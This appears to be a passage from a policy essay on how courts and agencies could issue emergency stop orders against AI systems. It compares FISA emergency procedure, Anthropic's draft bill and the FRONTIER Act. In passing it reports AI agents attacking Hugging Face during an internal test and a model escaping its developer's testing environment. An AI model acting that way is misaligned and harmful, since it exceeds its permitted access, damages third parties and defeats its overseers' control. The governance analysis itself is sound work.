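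The English procedure suits a three-way conflict better than the others because one judge can bind the government as well as the companies. The courts established this in a case much like *J.G.G.* On May 1, 1991, the Home Office put a Zairean asylum seeker on a plane while his case was before a judge, who thought the government's lawyer had promised to keep the man in the country. Late that night the judge ordered the government to bring the man back. The home secretary, Kenneth Baker, canceled the return the next day after lawyers advised him that the judge had no power to give a minister such an order. In July 1993, in *M v Home Office*, the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the judge did have that power. It upheld a finding of contempt against the office of home secretary, but not against Baker personally.

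That ruling came more than two years after the flight, too late to help the man on the plane, but it removed a legal objection that the next minister might have used. A duty judge could now hear the developer, the insurer and the agency on one call and make a temporary order covering all three. The part of the case concerning the agency would be a judicial review, in which the judge asks whether the agency acted within its powers.

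The judge might still know nothing about the agent. A judge asked to stop a flight has to know when it leaves and who is on it, but in this case two engineers may disagree about whether the fault even exists, with no time to call a third. The most sensible order that night might be to let the agent keep approving claims but hold all payments until morning. That would prevent the permanent loss, and the approved claims could still be paid if the insurer is right.

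### Acting first and going to a judge within seven days

US foreign-intelligence law reverses the usual order. The government normally needs permission from a special court to wiretap a suspected foreign agent in the United States. In an emergency, section 1805(e) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code lets the Attorney General authorize the surveillance first. The steps are:

1. The Attorney General reasonably determines that there is an emergency and that the facts would justify an ordinary order.
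2. Someone from the government tells a judge of the court at the time of the authorization.
3. The government applies to that judge as soon as practicable, and within seven days at most.
4. The surveillance must stop when the government has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses the application, or when seven days have passed without an order, whichever comes first.

The judge applies the same test as in an ordinary case, including whether there is probable cause to believe that the target works for a foreign power. If the judge refuses, the government generally can't use or disclose what it learned, except with the Attorney General's approval when the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury. Phone and internet companies have to help with the surveillance. Since the law passed in 1978, Congress has lengthened the deadline from 24 hours to 72 hours and then to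 seven days, which suggests that officials found it hard to prepare a good application quickly.

The target of surveillance is not in court to correct the government's mistakes. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. Those were ordinary applications, which officials had more time to prepare than emergency ones. Review of an AI stop order would be more reliable, because the developer or operator would know about the order at once and could answer the government in court.

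If a law let the federal agency stop the claims agent on the same terms, the agency could hold every payment at once, but it would then have to convince a judge or let the order lapse. At 500 payments an hour, a wrongful order could delay 84,000 valid claims in seven days, including some that people needed urgently. A shorter deadline would work better here, because the agency could check a sample of payments in a day or two.

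The same power would be much more dangerous if it covered orders to continue. If the agency could force the insurer to keep paying for seven days, a judge who then ruled against the agency could not recover the 84,000 payments. An order to delete a model or its data would be worse, since the judge might have nothing left to restore. Acting first makes sense only when the judge can later undo most of the effects, which usually limits it to orders to hold or pause. Even a pause can do permanent harm if people depend on the system for urgent care.

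The government acted against Fable 5 without first going to a judge, and no law required it to go to one afterwards. Under a seven-day rule, it would have had to explain the threat to a court by June 19, four days before the customer Legion LegalTech sued. It might have persuaded the judge, or it might have lifted the controls before June 30 to avoid defending them in court.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

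Two proposals for a federal law differ on whether the Commerce Department or a court acts first. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would require the department to go to a federal court before blocking a model. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the department suspend a model without going to court first.

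| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Danger required | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Similar |
| While a judge considers the case | The model stays available unless the judge makes an interim order | The suspension stays in force unless the judge lifts it |
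| Time limits | Evaluators have 72 hours to report an imminent risk | Provisional orders lapse after about 45 days, and final ones last up to 90 days and are renewable |

Under Anthropic's draft, the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the case would go to a judge in Washington, D.C. The draft's instructions, quoted in Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), would require the judge to decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who test the model, and to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer,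 its users and the public.

Accounts of the draft mention no deadline for the judge. If an evaluator used the full 72 hours, the department took two days to write its case, and the judge took the six days typical of a TRO, the model would stay available for 11 days. That is longer than the six days over which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An ordinary TRO without notice could shorten this to a day or so, but the department would still need a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings.

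Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the approach in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wants a court to "act quickly in an emergency", as it can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power.

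Mowshowitz replies that workplace accidents do ordinary amounts of harm, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. The comparison with workplace safety also supports a faster procedure than the one Anthropic's critics found in the draft. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the labor secretary can ask a district court to stop an imminent danger and can get a temporary restraining order without notice, lasting up to five days. Mowshowitz calls this taking the thing down and arguing later "with a fig leaf". If Cimino wants the same for AI, the bill could explicitly provide for it and require the judge to rule within a day.

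Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft requires the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. The omission matters because the judge already has to predict a danger that may never have happened before. Government lawyers would certainly raise the harm of leaving the model available, but the judge might think Congress had left it out on purpose. One additional sentence in the draft could require the judge to consider it.

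Calvin also thinks the draft would make it harder to get a court to block a model. Hashim reports that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. A state attorney general who saw the danger before the federal government did would have to persuade the Commerce Department to act. Cimino has said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He wants the new version to make clear that states keep a role in regulating a developer's ability to shut down its models.

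The fight over Fable 5 shows why Anthropic wanted a judge first. Under its draft, the government would have had to show on June 12 that the jailbreak created an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Given the evidence Amazon's researchers had collected, a judge would probably have refused. The judge would also have owed the government none of the deference that Judge Katsas gave it in the export case. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thinks Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than the government being unable to enforce them against everyone.

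The draft might not have prevented the Fable order, though. Stanciuc reports that it bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, but the Commerce Department itself sent the Fable letter. Cimino says the bill would not replace export controls. If so, the department could still send another letter like Lutnick's, and would probably do that rather than seek a hearing before a skeptical judge. Anyone who wants a court to rule first would need to block such letters or subject them to the same review.

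Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could quickly suspend or limit the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* and BillTrack50. The Attorney General could then sue in the federal trial court in Washington to enforce the secretary's order, and courts would have to handle these cases fast. A developer that disobeyed could face civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and someone who disobeyed willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

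The power over internal use matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, not after a release. But the secretary would still have to know about the test, and that attack probably did too little damage to qualify. Neither bill would help much in the claims dispute. If each disputed payment were $2,000, the agent would pay out $1 million an hour and take about six weeks to reach $1 billion.

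The sponsors have said little about the emergency power. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026), they stressed transparency, independent audits and a single national standard. Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules. Representative Erin Houchin pointed to the model that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. Representative Suhas Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect but could pass.

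Forty-five days would be long enough for a judge to hear both sides properly, since Judge Lin needed 17 days in Anthropic's case against the Department of War. The danger is that nobody hurries, or that the secretary uses the suspension as a threat in some other dispute. If a 90-day order followed a provisional one, a safe model could be suspended for 135 days even without a renewal. If METR's trend held, rival models would by then be able to handle tasks more than twice as long as when the suspension began, so the developer might win in court but find that few customers still wanted its model.

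A deadline like the one for emergency surveillance would reduce this risk. The secretary could suspend the model at once but would have to apply to a judge within seven days, with the developer present, or the order would lapse. If the judge then took 17 days, the whole process would last 24 days, about half the length of the provisional order. Mowshowitz wants something similar, a formal way to take a model down that the developer can quickly challenge in court. He takes the risk of abuse seriously, particularly through threats, but points out that the government already acts first in practice and did it badly with Fable 5.

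Any judge would still need reliable evidence. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and be paid by the developer, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Mowshowitz adds that the evaluator may be the government's only source of information inside the company. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators and require the very largest developers to use them at least every six months. A judge with a recent report from a licensed evaluator could probably rule sooner than one who had to decide which company's engineers to believe.

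LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both houses pass it first. If it lapses, the sponsors could introduce it again.

### Slowing the release instead of hurrying the judge

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the blocking power in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of development. Amodei rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

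Amodei's speed limit might include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He proposes this to keep development under control, but it would also give judges time to rule. If the government wanted to block the next step and the developer objected, a court could take 17 days, or even the 47 days typical of a preliminary injunction in a trade-secret case, and still rule before the wait ended. The case would not delay the developer further, because it would have had to wait that long anyway.

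Embedded evaluators could save more time at an earlier stage. At OpenAI, 22 days passed between the June alert and the first steps to stop the tests. An evaluator who saw that alert and could report it outside the company might have started the legal process before the agents reached Hugging Face. A wait before release would not help with a fault that appears afterwards, since by then the system is running and people depend on it.

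### Specialist tribunals and mediation

US Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell makes the case for a specialist AI tribunal. Ordinary judges have to divide their attention among many kinds of case and can't study every new technology, as Dominguez Braswell (2025), in *Law at the speed of innovation*, points out. Adjudicators who already understood how AI systems work and fail would know which questions to ask and when they needed an expert. The article offers three possible forms:

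- an agency tribunal like the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which decides disputes between the labor secretary and employers over safety citations
- a tribunal for private disputes that hears a case only when both sides agree
- an advisory body to which ordinary courts could send technical questions without giving up the decision

The safety commission would be a poor model for emergencies. An employer that contests a citation in good faith normally doesn't have to fix the problem until the commission issues a final order. If an AI tribunal copied this rule, the insurer could keep a faulty claims agent running by contesting the order to stop it. The labor secretary can still go to an ordinary court when the danger is imminent, so workplace safety uses generalist judges for its most urgent cases even though it has a specialist tribunal.

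A tribunal that depends on consent has the same limits as arbitration, and the agency would probably not consent. The advisory version looks more useful for a quick ruling. A duty judge could ask a neutral engineer at 9:00 p.m. whether the insurer's proposed shutdown would really end every process, and get an answer before signing the order. Someone would have to pay engineers to be on call, and those engineers would need to be independent of the few companies that employ most of the experts. Dominguez Braswell accepts that a tribunal would have drawbacks and presents it as an idea to explore.

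Mediation is a slower way to get an order, because a mediator can't impose one. JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents* recommends it for disputes like the one between OpenAI and Hugging Face. JAMS sells mediation, so it has an interest in recommending it, but some of its arguments are good. Few engineers understand how such an incident happened, the companies may need to cooperate afterwards, and damages do little to prevent another incident. Neutral experts could meet both sides in private, establish what happened, and help them agree on testing and on how to warn each other. JAMS accepts that mediation can't replace a forensic investigation, compulsory reports to regulators, or the rights of people who aren't part of the mediation.

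None of this would have stopped the intrusion, because OpenAI did not know for ten days that its own agents were responsible. But an agreement made beforehand might have helped Hugging Face respond. JAMS suggests companies agree to give each other's security staff authenticated access to capable models during an attack. Hugging Face's staff could then have used a commercial model to analyze the intruders' log from the start, without losing time to the safety filters.
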